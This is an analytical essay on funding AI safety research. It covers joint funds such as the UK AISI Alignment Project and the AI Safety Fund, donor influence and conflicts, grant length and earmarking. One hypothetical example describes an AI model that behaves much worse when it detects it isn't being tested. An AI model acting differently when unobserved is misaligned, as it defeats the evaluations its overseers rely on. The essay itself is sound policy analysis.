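Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average would be £450,000.

### Who holds the partners' money

Judging by its rules, the Alignment Project is closer to a shared application with co-funding than to the "global fund" UK AISI calls it. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the grantee's agreement is with "the funder(s)". Projects that UK AISI pays for directly should last four to six months, while those in the wider programme can last six to 24 months. Only some partners accept applications from companies. UK AISI's own agreement isn't negotiable, but its *How to apply* says other funders may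 set different terms.

These differences would be hard to explain if all the money were in one account. Most likely, each partner pays for particular projects under its own contract, though some may have handed their money to UK AISI. The rules don't identify who holds each partner's share. OpenAI's money seems to be handled separately, because Renaissance Philanthropy, another coalition member, helps administer it.

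The partners have more say than ordinary donors to a pooled fund. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each may score full applications by its own criteria. UK AISI and its partners may also remove an application if the applicant doesn't pass their legal and financial checks. It is unclear from the guidance whether one partner can do this alone, which would give it something like a veto over the others' grants. But partners have little influence over the shortlist, so an applicant whom the Sponsors turned down in the first stage in effect lost access to sixteen funders.

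The terms a grantee receives depend on which partner pays. UK AISI's projects are short, probably because the government's financial year ends in March, about four months after the planned November decisions. UK AISI also pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones. The four researchers from the earlier example have $60,000 in the bank and spend $40,000 a month, so they would need their first payment within two weeks of the end of the first month. A university can wait longer, but a group like this would have to ask for the single advance payment that UK AISI makes in exceptional cases.

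The programme is not permanent, even with sixteen partners. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a second round was due to open in summer 2026. UK AISI now says on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It gives no reason there, but expects to offer other academic grants. The partners can still fund researchers separately, but applicants have lost the shared form because one host changed its plans.

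### Computing power as a donation

Some partners contribute computing power as well as, or instead of, cash. Transformer reported at launch that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic would do so, and the technology news site DIGIT valued the cloud credits at up to £5 million. If the £27 million includes the full £5 million in credits, the average project receives about £367,000 in cash instead of £450,000.

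A grantee benefits from credits only if it would otherwise have bought the same computing. The four researchers spend $5,000 a month on it. If they won a one-year package of $100,000 in cash and $100,000 in credits that expire when the project ends, they would use $60,000 of the credits and lose the other $40,000. The $200,000 package would therefore be worth $160,000 to them, and they would still need $320,000 from elsewhere for staff and rent.

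Computing credits are worth more to a group that trains large models or runs thousands of experiments, as long as it can use the provider's machines. A joint fund should report cash and credits separately, and count credits only when grantees use them. Otherwise a company can appear to give more than grantees receive.

### Checking OpenAI's claim of no influence

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money pays for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one.

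The dates partly support this. Full applications were due on 15 October 2025 and UK AISI planned to decide by 19 November, three months before OpenAI's announcement. But UK AISI announced the 60 grants together with OpenAI's contribution, so the final list may have changed in between. OpenAI may also have been discussing the grant for some time before announcing it.

OpenAI could also choose among the vetted projects and still truthfully say that it hadn't influenced UK AISI's process. At the average grant size, £5.6 million would pay for about twelve projects, and OpenAI could pick the twelve it liked best from the list.

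To check the claim, an outsider would need to know which partner paid for each project and how the projects ranked before OpenAI joined. If OpenAI's money went to the next twelve projects in the ranking, the claim would be true. Publishing the ranking might embarrass grantees near the bottom, but an auditor could privately compare it with the record of who paid for what and publish the result. The auditor should also read OpenAI's agreement with whoever holds the money, since it may contain conditions the announcement left out.

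### The Frontier Model Forum's fund

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, chose an outside administrator for its AI Safety Fund. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and two foundations in committing over $10 million to the fund. According to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Meridian Institute would administer it with help from an advisory committee. The committee would include independent experts and experienced grantmakers, but also experts from AI companies.

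The AI Safety Fund was closer to a true pool. In one of its calls, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), the fund describes itself as independent of its donors and promises that criticism of them won't rule out an award. Applicants had to comply with a conflict of interest policy and confirm that they could sign a standard grant agreement. Other calls at about the same time offered $350,000 to $600,000 for research lasting up to a year, according to the grant-listing site fundsforNGOs.

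But a donor can shape research without choosing any grants. The AI Safety Fund's rules limited funding to research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. A group couldn't get money to test a model before its release, however independent the administrator was.

The fund also lost its outside administrator when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and is now spending what remains on narrow projects. In December 2025, its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. By then, an association of AI companies was running a fund that pays for tests of those companies' models. The donors could have prevented this by stating in the original agreement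 who would appoint a replacement administrator.

### The 2026 call on interacting AI systems

The $10 million call from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org works more like the Alignment Project. Applicants filled in one form, which Schmidt Sciences handled for all the partners. They could ask for up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million, over one or two years. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the partners consider applications jointly, and whichever partner funds a project may add its own conditions.

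Applicants therefore had to write a budget without knowing whose rules would apply. If Schmidt Sciences pays, indirect costs can't exceed 10% of the award, and a two-year project normally receives a one-year gift with no guarantee of a second. A careful applicant would plan for both limits, so Schmidt Sciences' restrictions affect projects it may never fund. The partners could have avoided this by agreeing on common terms, or by asking for a detailed budget only after deciding who would pay.

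The partners also shaped the research agenda. Three publications inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the first selection criterion is how well a proposal fits the agenda. This is reasonable because the partners know the subject, but it disadvantages researchers who think the partners have missed the main danger.

The table compares the three programmes.

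| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | £27M | over $10M | up to $10M |
| Run by | UK AISI | Meridian, then the Frontier Model Forum | Schmidt Sciences |
| Donors' part in selection | May score full applications | Company experts on the advisory committee | Consider applications jointly |
| Terms for grantees | Depend on who pays | Standard agreement | Depend on who pays |

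### Rules for keeping donors at a distance

None of these programmes keeps donors entirely out of selection. A stricter fund would let donors agree on its purpose and budget, then have people who don't work for them choose the grants. The more successful World Bank trust funds worked this way. Evaluators could still ask a company's staff technical questions, as long as they kept a record of the answers and didn't show the staff the rankings.

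Evaluators and advisers can have conflicts of interest too. UK AISI lists seven advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus. It describes Zico Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but Transformer identified him in July 2025 as a member of OpenAI's board. Another adviser is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants.

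Setting a research focus is different from choosing grants, and UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. Outsiders would need a public register of each adviser's and assessor's interests and recusals to check how well this works. In a small field, almost everyone qualified to judge has some conflict, so publishing conflicts is more realistic than banning them.

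A fund can also cap each donor's share of the total. If the other donors give *R* and the cap is *c*, the largest gift the fund can accept is *Rc*/(1 − *c*). The Alignment Project's partners other than OpenAI account for £21.4 million, so a 20% cap would have limited OpenAI to £5.35 million, slightly less than it gave, and a 10% cap to about £2.4 million. Astralis says no single donor dominates its pool, though Manifund gives no figure for this.

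For a fund with several corporate donors, a cap on their combined share would be more useful than a cap on each donor's share. Four companies giving 15% each would all satisfy a 20% individual cap while supplying 60% of the money. Outsiders can't calculate the combined share for the Alignment Project because they know only OpenAI's contribution.

Astralis goes further and bans money from major AI companies and their employees, as well as from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It still planned to reach around $100 million in 2026. But the ban will exclude more money if Anthropic's employees start giving away the roughly $23 billion of stock they have pledged. A fund could instead refuse money from companies but accept it from employees who have no control over selection, although many would still own shares in their employer.

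In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to ensure that Coefficient's AI policy grants can't increase the value of its own investments. The foundation reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The rule doesn't remove other financial interests that Coefficient's individual donors may have in AI.

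The Alignment Project's venture capital partners take shares in the companies they back. This may be the only way to attract investors, but it means they profit if those companies sell safety products to AI developers. They therefore shouldn't help judge nonprofit projects that might show the products don't work.

### Grantees who don't want to offend a donor

These rules restrict what donors can do, but grantees may still try to please them. Suppose the four researchers discover that one company's model behaves much worse when it detects that it isn't being tested. The company had no part in choosing them for a grant, but they use its computing credits, want access to its next model and may soon apply to another fund it supports. They might publish the result without naming the model, or choose a less contentious topic next time, even though nobody asked them to.

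It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write. The AI Safety Fund's promise about criticism covers applications to that fund, but not a researcher's later dealings with the companies behind it. The Alignment Project's rules are less reassuring, because any limits on publication depend on the project and the funder. UK AISI advised applicants to clarify the funder's requirements before sharing results. Joint funds should guarantee in every grant agreement that researchers may publish without a donor's approval.

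The way partners combine their money also affects which grantees have a reason not to criticize a funder. If the Alignment Project had pooled everything, OpenAI would have paid 21% of each of the 60 grants. If OpenAI instead paid the full cost of twelve projects, those twelve would depend on it heavily and the other 48 not at all. That could be an advantage if the host assigns projects carefully, so that governments and foundations pay for tests of OpenAI's models and OpenAI pays for work that is unlikely to embarrass it.

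Much of the Alignment Project's portfolio is of the second kind. One grant pays economists at Yale and MIT to study how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems. The conflict of interest is greater in the Frontier Model Forum's smaller fund, because its main purpose is to test advanced models and its donors make several of the leading ones. Governments can also have conflicts of interest. The British government promotes the Alignment Project partly as a way to increase trust in AI and speed up its adoption, so a group with evidence for slowing adoption might hesitate to publish it.

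Supporters of company funding usually reply that companies bring money, computing power and access to models that researchers couldn't get otherwise. The argument about money is now fairly weak for a fund as a whole, because OpenAI's $7.5 million equals about 2% of what Coefficient committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. A fund with enough cash can also buy computing power.

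Only the companies can provide access to unreleased models, but the Frontier Model Forum's fund excluded research on such models. The Alignment Project offers API credits, which pay for the use of models through a company's online service, but its published terms don't guarantee early access. OpenAI argued that independent researchers are most useful for conceptual and exploratory work, much of which doesn't need a company's help.

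A fund that accepts company money should also ask for early access to models and get the company to agree in writing not to withdraw it because of an unwelcome result. If the company offers only cash, a fund that tests its models would do better to look for another donor.

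## Choosing how many years to commit

A group that publishes an unwelcome result needs to know that it can still pay salaries afterwards. Its financial security depends on how far ahead the funder has promised money and on which conditions would let the funder stop paying.

### Four kinds of promise

Under a firm multi-year commitment, the funder must pay for every year promised unless the grantee breaks the law or the agreement. With annual renewal, the funder pays for one year and then decides again. With conditional tranches, the funder sets the total at the start, but the later payments remain uncertain. In a rolling extension, the funder reviews the group every year and, if satisfied, adds another year. A group that starts with two years of money then always has between one and two years left. If the funder declines to extend, the group still has a year to find other money or close down.

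Hiring shows the difference most clearly. Suppose that in the ninth month of their grant, the four researchers from the earlier example try to hire someone who has a permanent job. They can guarantee three months' pay under annual renewal, 15 months under a two-year rolling extension, and 27 months under a firm three-year promise. Some people can take a job with three months of guaranteed pay, but someone with a mortgage or a visa that depends on the job probably can't, so short promises affect who works in the field as well as how many people do.

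Computing contracts raise a similar problem. The group spends $60,000 a year on computing. Suppose a provider offers 30% off for a three-year contract, which reduces the total from $180,000 to $126,000. If the group's grant ended after one year, it would still owe $84,000 for machines it no longer used, and it has only $60,000 in savings. On average, the discount saves money if the chance of losing the grant after a year is below 45%. But even then, a group this small could go bankrupt if it lost the grant, so under annual renewal it will probably pay full price.

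The length of a commitment also influences which questions researchers choose. A group that must apply for renewal in month nine has a reason to choose a question that will produce a presentable result by month eight. Conditional tranches may ease or worsen this pressure, depending on the condition. Requiring two published papers may lead the group to choose easier questions, but if the funder asks only for an honest account of what the group tried, a failed experiment doesn't put the next tranche at risk. A rolling extension reduces the pressure because a bad year jeopardizes only the most distant year of funding.

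### What annual renewal saves

Suppose a larger group needs $2 million a year for three years, with a 20% chance that the first year shows its work to be unsound. A firm three-year commitment costs $6 million either way. Under annual renewal, the funder stops after the first year if the work proves unsound and keeps the remaining $4 million, so it saves an expected $0.8 million.

The funder has to weigh this against the harm that uncertainty about renewal does when the work is sound, which is 80% of the time. Let *V* be the value of three years of sound work, measured as the amount the funder would have to spend on its other grants to achieve as much, and let *L* be the fraction of that value lost to the uncertainty. Annual renewal loses an expected 0.8*LV* and saves $0.8 million, so the firm promise is better if *L* is greater than $1 million divided by *V*. If sound work is worth exactly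 the $6 million it costs, the threshold is one sixth.

A group that ran at half speed for six months around each of its two renewals would lose a sixth of its work. That seems high for a group on good terms with its funder, but not for one whose best people start looking for other jobs every autumn.

One sixth is too high a threshold, however, for most grants that a sensible funder would make. Work that is worth $6 million if sound, and nothing if unsound, has an expected value of only $4.8 million. Even with annual renewal, its expected cost is $5.2 million, so the funder should turn the project down. The more valuable the project, the less insecurity it takes to wipe out the saving. If sound work is worth twice its cost, the threshold drops to a twelfth, or half speed for three months around each renewal.

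In general, the threshold is *pS* / [(1 − *p*)*V*], where *p* is the chance that the work proves unsound and *S* is the money the funder keeps by stopping. The table gives this threshold for several arrangements. A firm three-year promise is better if the loss from insecurity exceeds the percentage shown.

| Arrangement | Expected cost | Threshold if sound work is worth $6M | Threshold if worth $12M |
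|---|---|---|---|
| Firm for three years | $6.0M | – | – |
| Firm for two years, third year conditional | $5.6M | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Firm for one year, then six months' notice | $5.4M | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Firm for one year, then conditional tranches | $5.2M | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Annual renewal | $5.2M | 16.7% | 8.3% |

Conditional tranches cost the same as annual renewal if the only condition is that the work has proved sound. But they should cause less worry, because the funder has already set the money aside and the group knows what it must show. On these figures, conditional tranches are at least as good, provided the condition is clear.

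Six months' notice adds $1 million to the cost of stopping, but the funder has to pay it only one time in five, so the expected cost is only $0.2 million. For a project worth $12 million, the notice period covers its cost if it reduces the loss from insecurity by about two percentage points, or roughly three weeks of work over three years.

The calculation overstates the benefit of annual renewal because it assumes that the review is always right. Suppose the reviewers spot only half of the unsound projects and wrongly stop one sound project in ten. The expected saving from stopping unsound projects falls from $0.8 million to $0.4 million. If sound work is worth $12 million, spread evenly over the three years, each wrongful stop loses $8 million of value and saves $4 million, for an expected loss of $0.32 million. The net benefit of annual renewal is then $80,000.

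The group will usually be the first to know that its work is unsound. Under annual renewal, it has a strong reason to keep quiet until the next payment arrives. With a firm promise, it can admit the problem and, if the grant lets it, use the other $4 million for something better. If the new work achieves three-quarters as much per dollar as the funder's other grants, the firm promise wastes $1 million in the bad case instead of $4 million, so the expected saving from annual renewal falls from $0.8 million to $0.2 million.

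Reviews also take grantmakers' time, and Coefficient Giving says lack of that time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. At Muehlhauser's figure of $30 million in grants a year for a new grantmaker, each week spent on a renewal delays nearly $600,000 of other grants.

### When the money arrives late

This calculation still lacks an estimate of how much harm insecure funding does. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) measured part of that harm by studying the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which lasts four or five years and can then be renewed. The study included only grants that the NIH renewed, so every lab in the sample eventually got its money. In more than a fifth of cases, however, the new funding started over 30 days after the old funding ended. The study used tax and earnings records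 to compare people in the labs with these gaps with people in labs whose money arrived on time.

In labs with only one R01, a funding gap increased the share of people without a US job by 3 percentage points, or about 40%, and the effect lasted at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs, while professors kept their jobs. About half of those who no longer had a US job seem to have left the country, and most of them published less. Those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than their peers in labs without a gap. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that even a month or two is enough to make people leave.

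These departures alone account for far less than a sixth of a lab's work. But labs with one grant also cut their spending sharply while they waited, and the comparison leaves out the effect of worrying before each renewal, because the labs that were paid on time had worried too. The study supports the idea that insecure funding considerably reduces a lab's work, but it doesn't show that the loss exceeds a sixth.

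Its most useful result for AI safety is that a funding gap had no measurable effect on anyone's job or pay in labs with several R01s. A group that depends on Coefficient alone is like a lab with one grant. A second funder can therefore partly substitute for a longer commitment, even if it gives much less, as long as its money can cover salaries during a gap. The parallel isn't exact, because AI safety researchers can often move to an AI company. That might make them quicker to leave than a biology postdoc, though leaving would also do them less harm.

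Fast renewal decisions can also make up for a short commitment. The NIH typically takes 8 to 20 months from application to payment, so a lab has to apply long before it has many results. Resolution had a confirmed grant from Coefficient six weeks after their first conversation. If a funder can reliably decide on renewals that quickly, and does so six months before the money runs out, a two-year grant leaves grantees far less exposed to a funding gap than an NIH grant of the same length.

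### Do longer grants produce bolder research?

Funders often say that long grants let researchers take risks. The best-known evidence comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), a study of biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity. The institute appointed investigators for five years, usually renewed them at least once and let them change projects. Its first review was lenient, and if it ended an appointment, it kept paying for two more years while the researcher looked for other money. The NIH, by contrast, funded defined projects for three to five years and was less forgiving of failure at renewal.

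The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks outstanding scientists, so its investigators would probably have done better than average on any grant. To account for this, Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the investigators, and compared each person's work before and after appointment. By their preferred estimates, the investigators published 39% more papers than the prizewinners and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work.

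Azoulay and colleagues read these flops as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks, and as evidence that the institute hadn't simply picked rising stars. But the flops are weaker evidence than they seem, because their number grew no faster than the number of papers. On these figures, the share of papers that flopped barely changed, while the share that reached the top 1% rose by about 40%. We would also expect that pattern if the committee were good at identifying talent. The investigators' topics also changed more after their appointment, and a wider range of journals cited them, which is better evidence of exploration.

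Even if the whole effect is real, it isn't clear that longer terms caused it. The investigators' five-year terms were only somewhat longer than many R01s. The investigators also had more freedom, better feedback and more prestige, and may have had more money and attracted better students. In Manso's theory, which underlies the study, a funder encourages exploration by tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success. Researchers have to believe that short-term failure won't be punished, as Azoulay told MIT News, so the funder does best to commit in advance not to stop after a bad start, even when stopping would make sense at the time.

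One of the paper's examples suggests that an ordinary grant can be long enough. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three proposed projects, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals. The NIH funded him anyway, and he put almost all his effort into the project the reviewers disliked. He had strong results within four years, and the work later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Capecchi believed he would have lost his funding without those results. If the NIH had reviewed his progress after one year, he would probably have had to choose a safer project.

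Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effect of a grant's length. They asked 4,175 American professors to imagine an unexpected grant, with its size set at random between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. Each professor then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow. Longer grants made professors with tenure more likely to choose riskier projects, but had no such effect on those without it. Longer grants also made professors in general less concerned with speed. However, changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15% to 30% shifted the answers by only one or two percentage points.

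Few AI safety researchers at nonprofits have anything like tenure, but that isn't necessarily a reason against giving them long grants. A longer grant can't postpone a professor's tenure deadline, whereas for someone at a small nonprofit the deadline is often the end of the grant. A longer grant might give that person the job security that tenured professors already have. Myers and Tham's survey covered only professors, so we can't tell from it whether this is true. Only about 3% of the people they emailed completed the survey, although those who did resembled the rest in funding and publications.

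In a second exercise, the professors were willing to give up only about $50,000, from a grant averaging roughly $780,000, for one more year to spend it. The extra year came with no extra money, so the answer measures only how much they valued a later deadline. A funder could easily misread it as proof that researchers don't value long commitments. The four researchers would surely give up more for a promised second year of salaries.

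Myers and Tham also found that very few American research grants last longer than six years, and that the typical grant they studied was $300,000 over three years. They suggest that funders may want to pay in stages while they learn about a risky project, or that financial rules may stop them from promising more. The NIH, for example, limits each segment of a grant to five years.

Some private donors have gone much further. The Ford Foundation's BUILD programme, which began in 2016, offered five-year grants that combined flexible funding with money for strengthening the organisation. MacKenzie Scott gives nonprofits large unrestricted gifts, usually in a single payment. Both donors chose organisations they already trusted, so anyone who compares their grantees with other nonprofits faces the same selection problem as Azoulay and colleagues, but has no prizewinners to use as a comparison group.

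Scott's method is the firmest commitment a donor can make, because she can't take the money back after a disappointing year or if her circumstances change. The grantee also decides how many years the money should last. If the $2 million-a-year group received all $6 million on the first day, it would earn about $360,000 in interest at 4%.

### Coefficient Giving's recent commitments

Coefficient has made most of the large multi-year promises in AI safety. The table gives the average per year where the term is public.

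| Grantee | Year | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 2024 | $5.0M | 2 years | $2.5M |
| BlueDot Impact | 2025 | $25.6M | 3 years | $8.5M |
| FAR.AI | 2025 | $28.7M | 3 years | $9.6M |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68M | 3 years | $22.7M |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | over $70M | 2 years | over $35M |
| Kairos | 2026 | $50M | 2 years | $25M |
| Resolution | 2026 | $108M, plus $52M with conditions | not stated | – |

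These terms are ordinary for American science, though the amounts are unusual. It's unclear from the announcements whether funding for the later years is guaranteed, since the funder might pay a grant "over three years" all at once or in yearly payments that it can stop. According to Manifund, Coefficient's public database doesn't list the Resolution and Redwood grants.

BlueDot's grants show how a funder can make longer commitments as it learns more about a group. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave BlueDot about $389,000 in June 2023, a year after an earlier grant, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*, which reproduces the funder's record. In August 2024 it recommended just under $5 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The three-year grant of $25,649,888, which Good Ventures lists as general support, followed in 2025, before those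 two years were up, so BlueDot in effect had a rolling extension.

The long grant left BlueDot free to change its plans. It was a training organisation when it received the money, and within about a year it had become one of the field's most active makers of small grants. A three-year grant restricted to running courses would have made that change much harder.

FAR.AI has five principal supporters, but Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces a record of $28.7 million from Coefficient in September 2025 to expand the research team, set up a governance team and cover related costs. FAR.AI may therefore still depend heavily on one renewal decision in 2028.

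Redwood's new money came about ten months after the $36 million that Stan reported. Two years is a fairly short commitment for a group that Coefficient Giving wants to grow quickly, because someone who joins in the second year will have less than a year of guaranteed funding. Candidates are probably reassured that Coefficient has returned early with more money before, but it isn't obliged to do so again.

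Resolution's $160 million grant is the clearest public example of conditional tranches. Its conditions concern hiring and computing, and neither requires a particular research result. Resolution says it will use the money either to speed up progress towards alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard, so a negative finding would also count as success. This tolerance for failure is broadly in line with Manso's theory.

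The condition on computing looks sensible, because Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI models that help with mathematical reasoning and nobody knows yet how much computing it will need or what the price will be. The hiring condition is riskier. If the $52 million became available only when the laboratory employed 40 researchers, hiring the fortieth would release all of it, and the laboratory would be tempted to hire someone it would otherwise have turned down. A funder can avoid this by releasing a fixed amount for each person who joins. The published terms don't show which method Coefficient chose.

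### When priorities change within months

Kairos, which runs training programmes for people entering AI safety, shows how quickly a plan can go out of date (Kairos, 2026). In January 2026 it had three staff and concentrated on programmes that could add participants cheaply. It changed its strategy in February, so if Coefficient had signed a three-year agreement tied to the January plan, that plan would have been out of date after about a month. In April Kairos argued that the field was shorter of generalists than of researchers. It had once estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to start having an impact, and it now puts this at five to nine months. By the time it announced its $50 million, it had 12 staff and planned to have 18 by the end of the year.

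The main argument for short commitments is that circumstances may change quickly. Coefficient thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, which would make a detailed plan for 2029 nearly worthless. Money promised for that year also can't fund a better idea that someone has in 2027. And if many new donors arrive, a group may find it far easier to raise money in 2029 than today.

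Coefficient uses the same facts to argue for giving more now. Organisations need time to hire and expand, so in its view money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. That is a good reason to pay early, but not to commit for many years. A funder who accepts this argument could offer the group $3 million a year for two years instead of $2 million a year for three, for the same total of $6 million. The group could hire faster, but it would have to start looking for its next grant a year sooner.

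The disagreement depends largely on whether a grantee can change direction. Suppose there is a 40% chance that events make the group's work obsolete after one year, and that sound work is again worth $12 million over three years. If the group can do nothing else, annual renewal saves an expected $1.6 million, and a firm commitment is better only if insecurity reduces the work's value by more than 22%. But if the group can switch to something 80% as good as the funder's other grants, annual renewal saves only $0.32 million and the threshold falls to about 4%. Kairos and BlueDot both changed course within a year, so for groups like them a long commitment is fairly safe if the funder hasn't fixed the plan. For a group built around one method or one expensive machine, the funder should keep the right to stop funding.

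This calculation leaves out the risk that a group may use the freedom of a long commitment badly. A team with three years of money can drift, lose its best people or keep working on a favourite idea that everyone else has given up. The funder's judgment of the people matters more as the commitment gets longer. That favours starting with a year or two and extending early, as Coefficient did with BlueDot, over giving a new group five years at the outset.

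The funder must also be able to keep its promise. A pooled fund whose donors decide each year how much to give can safely promise only what it already holds. According to Manifund, Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund over "three to seven years", which could mean from about €7 million to €17 million a year. Grantees can be fairly sure the fund will exist in 2028, but they can't be sure how much it will have to spend.

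Small funds also give up flexibility faster than large ones. If the Transformative AI Fund spent its entire $4 million a year on firm three-year grants, after a few years only about $1.3 million a year would be free for new grantees. After each year's payments, the fund would still owe $4 million on existing grants. If it instead promised each group one firm year followed by six months' notice, it would need about $2 million in reserve to cover the notice period for every group past its first year, and it could end any of those grants.

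## Deciding how tightly to earmark

A three-year grant is worth less if the grantee can spend it only on this year's plan, so a funder has to decide how tightly to earmark the money as well as how long to commit it.

### Degrees of restriction

The table applies five common degrees of restriction to the four researchers from the earlier example, who study how AI models behave when tested.

| Restriction | What the grant is for | What the group may do without asking |
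|---|---|---|
| General support | Its charitable work | Change subject, hire an accountant or start a training course |
| Theme | Evaluations of AI models | Study any question about evaluations |
| Programme | Research on whether models recognise tests | Change its methods and experiments |
| Project | One set of experiments and a paper | Change minor details |
| Single cost item | Computing | Run any experiment, but pay nobody |

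The earmarks in the last two rows restrict different things. A project grant fixes the experiments but may let the group move money between salaries and computing, while a grant for computing fixes what the money buys but may let the group choose the experiments. *Earmarking in the Multilateral Development System* (Weinlich, Baumann and colleagues, 2020), a study for the German government, accounts for such differences by placing earmarks on four separate scales: the level of the organisation that gets the money, the geographical area, the breadth of the subject, and whether the donor specifies a broad outcome or a particular activity.

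A donor can restrict some terms of a gift and leave others open. In October 2026, the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund. The subject is fairly broad, but the gift is limited to one country and one type of cost.

Donors can restrict what a fund may support, and the fund can restrict what a grantee may buy, but neither restriction requires the other. An AI safety fund can give general support to a group that works only on AI safety, because all of the group's work falls within the fund's purpose. If the recipient is a university, the fund has to restrict the grant to a programme or project to keep its promise to its donors.

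A fund can also protect its grantees from donors' restrictions. If one donor will pay only for evaluations and another will pay for anything, the fund can use the first donor's money to give general support to the evaluation groups it would have chosen anyway. This works as long as the restricted money is no more than the fund would have spent on evaluations without it. The same condition applies to restricted money within a grantee's own budget.

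### When an earmark changes spending

Suppose an organisation has $1 million of unrestricted money and would spend 60% of any budget on interpretability. A donor gives it another $1 million for interpretability only. The organisation now wants to spend $1.2 million of its $2 million on interpretability, so it adds $200,000 of its own to the donor's money and spends the remaining $800,000 on other work. The donation has added $600,000 to interpretability and $400,000 to other work, exactly as $1 million of general support would have done.

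The earmark changes the organisation's spending only when the restricted money exceeds 60% of the total, which happens above $1.5 million. With $2 million of restricted money, the organisation has $3 million in total and would choose to spend $1.8 million on interpretability, but it must spend $2 million. In general, an earmark has no effect until it exceeds *Fs*/(1 − *s*), where *F* is the organisation's unrestricted money and *s* is the share of any budget it would spend on the topic.

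| Share it would spend on the topic anyway | Limit with $1M of free money | Limit with $100,000 of free money |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $111,000 | $11,000 |
| 30% | $429,000 | $43,000 |
| 60% | $1.5M | $150,000 |
| 90% | $9M | $900,000 |

A $200,000 grant for interpretability therefore doesn't change the plans of an organisation with $1 million in unrestricted funding. An organisation with $100,000 in unrestricted funding would have to spend $200,000 of its $300,000 budget on interpretability, when it would have chosen to spend $180,000. Earmarks constrain small grantees most because a single grant can make up most of their budget. But a large organisation funded entirely by project grants may have just as little flexibility.

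An earmark below the limit only adds paperwork. An earmark above it overrules the people the donor chose to fund, which makes sense only if the donor has information they lack or has different goals.

The calculation assumes that the organisation can easily move its unrestricted money. If that money already pays people who can't do interpretability, nearly all of a new interpretability grant will go to additional interpretability work, at least until somebody leaves. Economists who study grants to local governments call a similar result the "flypaper effect", because more of the money sticks where the donor put it than simple arithmetic predicts.

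### Earmarking in international aid

Governments have far more experience of earmarking than AI safety funders do. According to Weinlich and colleagues, 79.4% of the UN development system's revenue in 2017 was earmarked, and about 92% of the earmarked money was for specific programmes and projects. Development Initiatives' *Trends in ODA through multilateral organisations*, which counts only official aid, puts the earmarked share for UN agencies at 60% in 2011 and 73% in 2021. The World Bank's earmarked share in 2021 was 24%.

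The United Nations (2025) reports that earmarked contributions grew by 44% in real terms between 2015 and 2023, while core contributions grew by 13%. But earmarked money can also fall faster. The United Nations reports that total contributions fell by 16% in 2023 and core contributions by only 5%, which implies that earmarked contributions fell by about 18%. This was partly because donors had given unusually large amounts for crises in 2022, particularly the war in Ukraine. OECD figures show that both kinds fell in 2024.

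In a 2014 OECD survey that Weinlich and colleagues cite, donors said their main reason for earmarking was to influence an organisation's agenda, followed by visibility. Many donors may not get the control they seek. Weinlich and colleagues found that government departments often couldn't properly oversee the projects they earmarked money for or follow up on the reports they had asked for. The departments also gave too little weight to their own staff time when deciding to earmark.

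In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) tested whether earmarking also harms the work itself. They collected data on 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020, and compared those with at least some earmarked money to those with none.

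Heinzel and colleagues' main analysis uses ratings from the World Bank's own evaluators, who score the quality of the Bank's work on each project from 1 to 6. Earmarked projects scored 0.06 points lower after adjusting for country, sector, year, project size and whether the project was a pilot, which is equivalent to one project in seventeen dropping by one grade. The cost difference was much larger. In a sample of about 3,100 projects, the Bank spent around 1.5 times as much supervising the earmarked ones.

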